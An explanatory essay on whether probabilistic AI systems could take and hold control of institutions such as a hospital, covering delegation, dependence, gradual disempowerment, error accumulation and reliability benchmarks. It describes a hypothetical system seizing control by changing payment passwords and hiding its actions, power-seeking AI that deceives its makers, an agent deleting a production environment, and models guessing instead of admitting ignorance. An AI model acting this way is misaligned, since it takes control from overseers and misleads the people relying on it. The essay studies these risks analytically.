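# Whether Probabilistic AI Systems Can Keep Control over Institutions, and What Would Limit Them

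## What it means for an AI system to hold control over an institution

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help run organisations. Banks use them to score loan applications, delivery firms to plan routes, and retailers to answer customers. Many of these systems are probabilistic, meaning they draw each output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers, and any answer may be wrong. Some people who study the risks of AI expect AI systems to end up permanently directing companies, agencies and even states. Others suspect that a machine with unreliable outputs could never hold such a position for long.

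Both views depend on what control means. Suppose a large hospital installs an AI system to set its budget. The system reads invoices, staff rotas and bed counts, and divides the money among the wards, operating theatres, pharmacy and maintenance crew.

### Influence, power and authority

Like firms, agencies, courts and states, the hospital is an institution, meaning a lasting organisation or set of rules that coordinates what many people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* entry describes such an institution as a structure of roles, each with its own tasks and rules, some ranked above others. The roles usually outlast the people who fill them. The entry also separates what makes up an institution from what keeps it going. Judges make up a supreme court, but the court survives because citizens accept its authority. An AI system could fill a role in the hospital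 and still lack the acceptance that a human in that role had.

At first the budget system may have only influence. It forecasts that the pharmacy will overspend, and the finance director moves some money after reading the forecast, though she could have ignored it. Then the hospital connects the system to its purchasing software, which rejects any order above a ward's allocation. A ward manager who thinks her allocation is absurd still cannot exceed it to buy dressings. The system now has power over her, because it determines what she can do whether or not she agrees.

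Authority is power held by someone or something that people accept as entitled to direct them. The budget system has authority if ward managers treat an allocation as something they ought to follow, as they would a ruling from the finance director. Philosophers also use the word in a moral sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* entry distinguishes morally legitimate authority from authority as a description of how people behave, and the entry on *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats authority as a right to rule and to issue commands. Only the descriptive sense matters for whether an AI system can stay in charge. Staff might accept a budget system that does not deserve their acceptance, for reasons that researchers who study obedience try to explain.

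An AI system can have power or authority without having both. If the managers never accept the system, they will borrow dressings from the next ward and keep unofficial stock without the purchasing software detecting it. If they do accept it, they may keep to their allocations even when no software enforces them.

### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of "losing control" of AI seldom establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions. Under this definition, someone who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and someone who wins a fair lottery didn't control the result, because they couldn't win reliably.

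Other definitions emphasize the ability to start and stop actions. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) builds on research about company boards that defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". By that definition, a hospital board that can switch off its budget system has a good deal of control over it, but by Chin and colleagues' definition it may have very little, because if it cannot then produce a budget, it achieves none of its own goals. This difference becomes important once an institution depends on a system.

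Chin and colleagues also distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* that achieves it. If the AI breaks even and protects emergency care because the board told it to, the board is in control and the AI is its instrument, however clever the AI's allocations are. The AI starts to count as an entity when it sets the targets itself, even if it isn't conscious. Chin and colleagues treat companies as entities because companies behave as if they had aims, and they treat AI systems that show enough goal-directed behaviour the same way.

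Goals come in levels, and an entity may control goals at one level but not at another. An AI system might decide how much overtime the surgical wards may use while the board still decides whether the hospital does surgery. Chin and colleagues define *f*(*g*, *s*) as "yes" when system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for at least one system *s* available to it. It is in control without qualification only if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for every goal it sets and every system it picks. A "yes" means a high chance of success, not a guarantee, so an entity can fail to achieve a goal on a given occasion without having lost control of it.

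They then name four things an entity must have.

To control an institution, an AI system must be able to set goals and to drop or replace them. For example, a hospital budget system set to break even will need a different goal in a winter when influenza patients fill every bed. If it cannot change the goal, it will keep cutting nurses' hours to meet a target that no longer makes sense.

To control an institution, an AI system needs a working control loop. It must sense its surroundings, decide what to do, act, and then sense again, including what its last action changed. In a hospital, for example, the AI reads invoices and bed counts, decides what to do, and makes or stops payments. It loses control if any of these steps fails, for instance if departments file their figures six weeks late, or if a payment reaches the right ward after the crisis there has passed.

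**Requisite variety**, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is a range of responses wide enough to counter the disturbances a system faces. Ashby's law expresses this requirement precisely in mathematical form. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety. So does a strong heater that someone has set never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues would say the strong heater has enough *intrinsic* variety (what the system can do) but too little *effective* variety (what it will do). A budget system that can only shift money between existing accounts has no way to counter a strike.

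**Aligned subsystems.** People in the hospital's wards have their own goals. These need not match the system's, but when the two affect each other, pursuing one must help the other or at least not harm it. For example, it is a problem if a surgeon wants to spend all her equipment money before the year ends to keep the same share next year, whereas her wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant. Tighter rules can reduce this problem, but a ward manager with no discretion cannot deal with unexpected events.

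Nobody meets all four requirements perfectly, so absolute control does not exist. Chin and colleagues compare ordinary control to a shepherd moving a flock without commanding each sheep. An AI system could likewise control a hospital without every ward obeying it, so one ward that ignored it would be little evidence that it lacked control.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of something without an AI system gaining it. In one of their examples, from December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing provider, and the outage that followed lasted more than 13 hours. Amazon lost control of something it cared about without Kiro gaining control of anything. AI can also swamp people with more material than they can handle, as when courts receive fake evidence that takes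 little work to generate and a lot to check.

The same could happen in the hospital if the budget system reissued every allocation hourly because it was reacting to noise in the data. Managers could not plan their rotas, the finance office could not say what anyone had spent, and the system would miss its own targets, so no one, including the system, would be in control.

This is a problem for both camps described at the start. Evidence that people are losing control of an institution is not enough to show that an AI system controls it. And if an AI system lost control of the hospital through its own errors, the board would not automatically regain it.

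### Delegation, dependence and seizure

An AI system could come to control the hospital by three routes, and they differ most in what it would take to reverse them.

*Delegation* is a decision, such as a board's vote to let the system set the budget, and the board can vote again. Albania's government delegated, at least on paper, when it appointed a chatbot named Diella as a minister in 2025. Klarna, a payments company, went further in practice. It reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it let its workforce shrink. Later it admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. Chin and colleagues use Klarna to show how a company can lose capacity by automating. The case also shows that a firm can take back a delegated job, at least when the job is customer service and the firm can still hire people who can do it.

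It is hard to tell from formal approval how much a board has delegated. The hospital board may sign the budget every March without ever changing a line. Manheim and Homewood describe processes that include a person to check a box but were not designed to respect that person's judgement. They also distinguish control, which acts before or during an operation, from oversight, which mostly reviews it afterwards or works through general policy. An auditor who finds an overspend in June can prevent further overspending only if someone can stop the July payments.

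*Dependence* is the state in which an institution can no longer work without a system, or can do so only with great difficulty. It can arise without anyone deciding to hand over control. The hospital's budget analysts retire and nobody replaces them. Their spreadsheets stop matching the accounts. After some years, the board still has the legal right to switch the system off but no practical way to do it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a causal chain in which institutions delegate more because human deliberation looks slow and expensive compared with a machine. In this account, people then lose the capacity they no longer use, and the loss becomes irreversible because without that capacity they cannot contest decisions.

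Some evidence supports the early links of that chain. In randomised trials that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after the experimenters withdrew it, compared with 73% for people who never had one. But the trials tested individuals on short tasks, whereas a hospital loses skill mainly by not hiring. The last link is weaker, because a hospital without budget analysts can recruit them from another hospital nearby that still has some. Whether the loss can be reversed therefore depends on how many institutions stop employing such staff at the same time.

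*Seizure* means the system takes control against the will of the people who had it. The budget system might change the passwords to the payment accounts, or hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* page describes the general fear that AI systems will develop interests at odds with humanity's, become power-seeking without their makers' knowledge, and deceive people about their intentions. It adds that people could lose power even if developers prevented all of that. Delegation and dependence require only that the system be useful, while seizure requires it to have aims of its own and the skill to conceal them.

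One route to control can lead to another. A board that delegates decisions to an AI system in the first year may depend on it by the tenth, and once everyone depends on the system, seizing control would be easier or unnecessary.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The main account of dependence, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is about whole societies. It argues in six steps that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover.

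1. Large societal systems at present serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People act on them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. And the systems need human labour and thought in order to function, which gives people leverage even when nobody is using it on purpose. A state that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing.
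3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition speeds up the change, because a firm or government that keeps slower human decision-makers falls behind rivals that do not.
4. Societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The damage spreads from one domain to the next. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and these in turn alter the economy.
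6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way. The authors regard this as effectively irreversible and as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which the hospital example illustrates. A ward manager can get an allocation changed because the hospital needs her to run the ward. If the ward could run without her, the hospital could ignore her complaint without consequence. Because nursing still requires physical work, she would keep her leverage longer than the analysts in the finance office, so the argument should apply sooner in some departments than in others.

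*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams outcompete others because they are more efficient, but their output drifts from what the people in them value, important work could move away from human values even while every document still carries a person's name.

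*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped halfway, societies would still need a great deal of human work, and the third step would stop halfway too. Progress shows no sign of stopping so far, so the assumption is fair for the next few years, but it is a much larger assumption over the decades that "irreversible" has to cover. Irreversibility is also hard to establish because, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both that humans lose influence and that they permanently lack any realistic means to restore it. The six steps make a stronger case that humans would lose influence than that the loss would be permanent.

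Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence, but their argument could be correct even if no AI system controlled anything, in the sense of setting goals and reliably achieving them. An economy might drift away from human wishes without any person or machine directing it. The argument also leaves open whether a probabilistic AI system could take control and keep it.

### What staying in control would take

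Running the hospital well for one quiet year is little evidence that a budget system can sustain control over it. To do that, the system would have to withstand at least four kinds of trouble.

To keep control over an institution, an AI system would have to withstand shocks, opposition and staff turnover. Shocks such as an epidemic or a collapse in funding call for responses outside its routine. Its opponents might include a new finance director who wants to take the job back from it, a rival supplier or a union. The managers who learned to work with the system will also leave, and their successors may not trust it, or may trust it so completely that they stop reporting its mistakes.

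To keep control of an institution, an AI system would also have to retain it when its underlying model is replaced. Suppliers update and retire AI models far more often than hospitals replace their boards. If version five pursues different goals from version four, it is doubtful that the same system kept control. Perhaps the supplier kept it, or perhaps all that lasted was people's habit of obeying whatever software fills that role. Lock-in, where nobody inside or outside an institution can change its goals or rulers any longer, is the extreme case of continuity, and it requires the goals to stay the same through every update.

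Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reviewed 130 works on loss of control and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compared the scenarios by severity and by persistence, which is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. Persistence is a useful measure here because lasting AI control would have to score high on it year after year. Many events that would make headlines score low, such as a 13-hour outage, which is over by the next day.

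### Limits beyond ethics and regulation

Many of the limits that now keep AI systems from running hospitals are moral or legal. Patients and professional bodies object, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight for certain uses. These limits can be strong, but they would disappear if people changed their minds or parliaments changed the law. A limit beyond ethics or regulation would still apply if nobody objected and no law forbade the arrangement.

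Some limits on an AI system's control would remain even if nobody objected to it. Suppose a hospital's board and staff are happy with the system that sets its budget, and no regulator oversees it. The system can still fail because no data source records what a ward needs, or because the power is out. Human behaviour can also create such a limit. A nurse who asks for twelve boxes of gloves because she expects to receive only eight may have no moral objection to the system, but her request makes its information about the ward less accurate.

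The most general candidate for such a limit is the argument from error, which starts from nothing more than the probabilistic nature of the system. It has four premises:

1. The system's outputs are uncertain.
2. This uncertainty produces errors, and the errors build up over time.
3. The system cannot correct the errors that have built up.
4. Uncorrected errors end the system's control.

If all four hold, a probabilistic system must eventually lose control of any institution, regardless of what anyone thinks or what laws they pass. Each of the four requires more than it first appears to.

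Uncertain outputs don't undermine control by themselves, because the definition requires a system to achieve goals reliably, and engineers routinely call equipment reliable when it works 95% of the time. Errors build up only if they push in the same direction or if each one leaves the hospital in a worse position for the next decision. If a system gives the pharmacy slightly too much in May and slightly too little in June, the two errors nearly cancel out.

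The third premise is a problem because a system that cannot correct its errors was never in control. A working control loop measures the effect of its last action and adjusts, so such a system fails the second of the four requirements. The argument then proves only that a system without control will not keep it. To support a stronger conclusion, its defenders have to show that uncertainty itself stops the loop from correcting errors, for instance because the part that checks for errors makes the same errors as the part that decides.

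On the fourth premise, Chin and colleagues observe that entities often regain control once they have fixed the underlying fault. A lorry driver who skids may slow down and still arrive. Such an error is recoverable, unlike a fatal error, which ends control permanently. Their example of a threshold between the two is the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments ruptured, but the iceberg ruptured five. The effect of an error therefore depends on both its size and the institution's margin for absorbing it.

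All four premises face the same difficulty. The hospital's human finance director is also uncertain, makes errors, and fails to correct some of them, yet hospitals under fallible directors have lasted for generations. Anyone who thinks errors must cause an AI system to lose control of an institution has to explain why its errors are worse than hers.

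## Random outputs and unreliable decisions

The first premise of the argument from error is that an AI system's outputs are uncertain. This covers two faults, inconsistency and inaccuracy, and a system can have either without the other. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is consistent but inaccurate. Engineers can remove most of the randomness from an AI system, but this does not correct its mistakes.

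### How a language model picks its words

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

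*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is a setting that engineers call temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one flattens them.

Suppose a ward asks for a new scanner, and the hospital's budget system has three possible words for its verdict. "Approve" has a score of 2, "defer" 1 and "reject" 0. The probabilities, rounded, are then:

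| Temperature | Approve | Defer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the temperature is set to 1, a ward manager who submits the same request three times has about a 69% chance of getting at least two different verdicts. At a temperature of 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token, so she should get the same verdict every time.

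The 67% is the probability that the model outputs that word at that point in the text, not the probability that approving the scanner is right. If the scanner is a waste of money, the system wrongly approves it about two times in three, and setting the temperature to 0 makes it do so every time.

In practice, even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

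The cause was rounding. Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and batch size affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

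A hospital could require a system that always gives the same answer to the same request, so that auditors could rerun any decision. Such a system could still treat two managers who want the same scanner differently if they described it in different words, as they usually would.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between a system's average answer and the right answer. *Variance* measures how widely the separate answers scatter around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, the parts add up exactly:

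error = bias² + variance

Suppose a ward needs £100,000 a month, and three systems each set its budget five times from the same data. In thousands of pounds:

| System | Five answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 85, 95, 100, 105, 115 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 82, 90, 94, 98, 106 | 94 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The three systems have the same error, but they would affect the ward very differently. System A leaves it £120,000 short over a year. System B gives it too much in some months and too little in others, and if the monthly errors are independent, the year's total is typically about £35,000 too high or too low.

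For a ruler that wants to stay in place, bias is usually more dangerous than variance. System A gives the same wrong answer each time, so asking again doesn't expose the mistake and averaging doesn't reduce it. The same people also bear the shortfall every month, which gives them a reason to organise against the system. Variance is easier to tolerate because anyone can detect it by asking twice, and averaging reduces it.

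Good average performance is not enough when a decision can't be undone. If one run in a thousand permanently deletes the payroll records, the successful runs don't restore them.

### Longer reasoning, more scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error dominates when language models fail. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It runs from 0, where a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes are pure scatter. System A would score 0, System B 1 and System C 0.64. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.)

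The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally sampling at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations, such as when someone wants to disconnect it.

On all of these tasks, the models' answers varied more when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly expected, since hard questions take longer. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question by median length and compared the two halves. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

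As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less incoherent, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The result was clearer in a more artificial experiment, in which the researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger, so they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

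The larger Qwen3 models still made fewer mistakes, even on the hardest questions, where they improved fastest. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall, as long as bias falls faster.

Scatter can also be reduced by averaging many answers, a method known as ensembling. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If System C averaged 32 independent drafts of the ward's budget, its variance would drop from 64 to 2, but its total error would drop only from 100 to 38, because bias would still contribute 36.

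Hägele and colleagues warn that ensembling is impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo its actions and try again. This applies to a payment that has already gone out, but less to a budget, which a system can draft 32 times before anyone sees it. Much of the work institutions do is paperwork that can be redrafted in the same way.

"The Hot Mess of AI" suggests that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If this is right, a system that tried to seize an institution and hold it for years would have trouble pursuing that goal consistently. However, the paper measured bias, or consistent error, only on tasks with an agreed right answer. It also acknowledges that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers specify a system's objective badly. A hospital's budget has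 no agreed right answer, and people disagree about what the budget is for, so bias probably matters more there than it did in these experiments. The models tested are also from 2025, and newer ones may produce less varied outputs.

### Reliability has lagged behind accuracy

A board deciding whether to hand over its budget would want to know more than how often a system succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their tests from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as a separate matter from average performance. They divide it into four dimensions:

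- **Consistency:** whether repeating a task gives the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether the system copes when a tool breaks, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence tells users when it will fail.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks the rules it works under, and how much harm results.

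Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first had 165 tasks that required web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second simulated an airline's customer service desk, where a model could issue refunds and change bookings. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where its provider allowed that setting.

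If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of its attempts at a task, the consistency of its results is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because a model that always fails is also consistent. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the others. Models that could do a task often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to tackle a problem.

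Other results were better. The newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, although on the web and file tasks they were not noticeably better at telling which of their attempts had failed. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, but many were more sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions, so two ward managers who word the same request differently might get different treatment.

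The newest models also broke the airline's rules least often. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be a problem in a system that sets budgets.

The evidence is narrow because Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks, after other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, and ran each set of tasks with a single software setup. Very high accuracy also guarantees high consistency. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a consistency score of at least 0.96. But 99% may still be far too low for a system that works unsupervised. The US aviation regulator's target, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

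### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An AI system that makes up a figure for what a ward spent last month is more dangerous than a finance director who doesn't know the figure. The director can admit that and find out, but nobody knows that the made-up figure needs checking.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how often models give wrong answers instead of declining, using factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, gets two wrong and declines eight has a hallucination rate of 20%, even though only 2% of its responses are false.

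In autumn 2026 the leading models' rates differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had a rate of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong, which means it guessed on somewhat more than half of the questions it couldn't answer.

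So a model can know a great deal and still be poor at recognising what it doesn't know. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, 57%, together with a hallucination rate of 86%. The habit isn't fixed, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. (The company removed the easiest questions in October, so these earlier figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.)

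Hallucination rates can vary widely between tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. A hospital board would have to ask what each rate is a percentage of, and whether the test questions resemble the ones its budget system will handle.

### Human officials scatter too

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes "noise audits", in which an organisation gives the same cases to several of its professionals and compares their judgments. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. One underwriter might ask for $9,500 and another for $16,700, and it was largely chance which of them a customer got.

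Judges' sentencing decisions are also unreliable. In 1981 Kevin Clancy and colleagues asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the defendants in 16 hypothetical cases. They were unanimous in only three cases on whether to send the defendant to prison. In one case the average prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

Judges also differ enormously in real cases, where they might take more care than those judges did with written descriptions. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians who applied for asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

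These studies compare different people, whereas running a language model repeatedly is more like asking one person the same question twice. People also give inconsistent answers when asked twice. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) had software professionals estimate the work in the same tasks on separate occasions, without telling them that tasks were repeated, and the two estimates differed by 71% on average.

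None of these studies tested people and models on the same cases, so they don't prove that AI systems are steadier than officials. Hägele and colleagues do report a survey in which one group ranked people, organisations, animals and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the survey recorded impressions, not behaviour.

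Still, the decisions of the people who run institutions now are probabilistic too. Courts and insurers manage this variation with appeals, guidelines and second signatures. In one respect an AI system is easier to manage, because auditors can give it the same case 30 times, each time with no memory of the earlier runs, which they can't do with a judge.

A more important difference is that one model can do the work of many officials. Suppose 40 hospitals replace their finance directors with the same budget system. Budget decisions will vary much less because the differences between directors are gone, but any bias in the system will affect every hospital. Directors who misjudge the cost of maternity care will not all err in the same direction, whereas a model that underestimates it will leave all 40 maternity wards short of money at once.

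## How errors add up over time

A hospital's budget system makes so many decisions that even a very low error rate will soon produce an error. The argument from error also depends on a second premise, that errors accumulate. By the simplest calculation of how they accumulate, something will go wrong within a few weeks.

### The chance of a perfect record

Suppose the system gets each decision right with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of *n* right decisions in a row is then *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.999, the system gets through 1,000 decisions without an error 37% of the time.

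| Success per decision | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A system that makes 20 decisions a day reaches 1,000 decisions in 50 days and 10,000 in less than a year and a half. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it make ten times as many decisions at the same risk.

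Engineers usually measure this kind of risk over time. The **hazard rate** is the chance of failing in the next short period, given no failure so far. If it stays constant at *h*, the chance of surviving until time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*)

and the **half-life**, the time after which the chance of having survived has fallen to one half, is ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.69 / *h*. A budget system that makes 20 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong has a hazard rate of 0.02 a day. Its half-life before the first error is about 35 days.

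Under a constant hazard, a system that has gone a year without an error is as likely to make one tomorrow as an identical system that a hospital installed this morning. Radioactive atoms decay this way. Whether AI systems fail this way is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from software tasks.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, timed skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) uses the results to calculate each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model has an even chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour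 task several times faster than a person would.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has sped up since that study. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon |
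|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR changed its task set and corrected its analysis during this period, so small differences in the table mean little. The last figure is especially uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the set contains few very long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described measurement as increasingly difficult.

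The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

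Horizons may also be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored automatically. OpenAI studied its own staff's use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one category. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from a different index of AI capability, but only a very large error would close the gap.

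A 12-hour time horizon is hard to apply to a hospital because its tasks differ in how much they depend on earlier decisions. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and approving invoices is similar. Managing the hospital through a funding crisis is closer to a single task that lasts for months, because each choice depends on the ones before it.

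### Ord's half-life, and why he gave it up

If a model has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work and the same chance of finishing the next day's, it has a 25% chance of finishing both. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used this example to explain METR's results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life.

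Under the proposal, the horizon for any other success rate *q* is ln *q* / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. That is about a third of the 50% horizon for 80% success, 1/69 for 99% and 1/693 for 99.9%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR had measured 15. For a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon, it gives about ten minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step fails the task, and that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, that implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at fixing earlier errors, though Ord noted that it could also be because the human data mixed stronger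 and weaker workers.

In February 2026 he withdrew the constant hazard. Another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, the Weibull curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

The parameter *s* stretches the curve along the time axis, and *κ* (kappa) sets how the hazard changes over time. If *κ* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as before. The hazard falls over time if *κ* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The fitted *κ* was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

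This sounds like good news for an AI system that wants to last, but it depends on the length of the job. Here is what the Weibull curve implies for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| *κ* | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | 40-hour task | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% | 9 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 50% | 20% | 31 seconds |
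| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 31% | under half a second |

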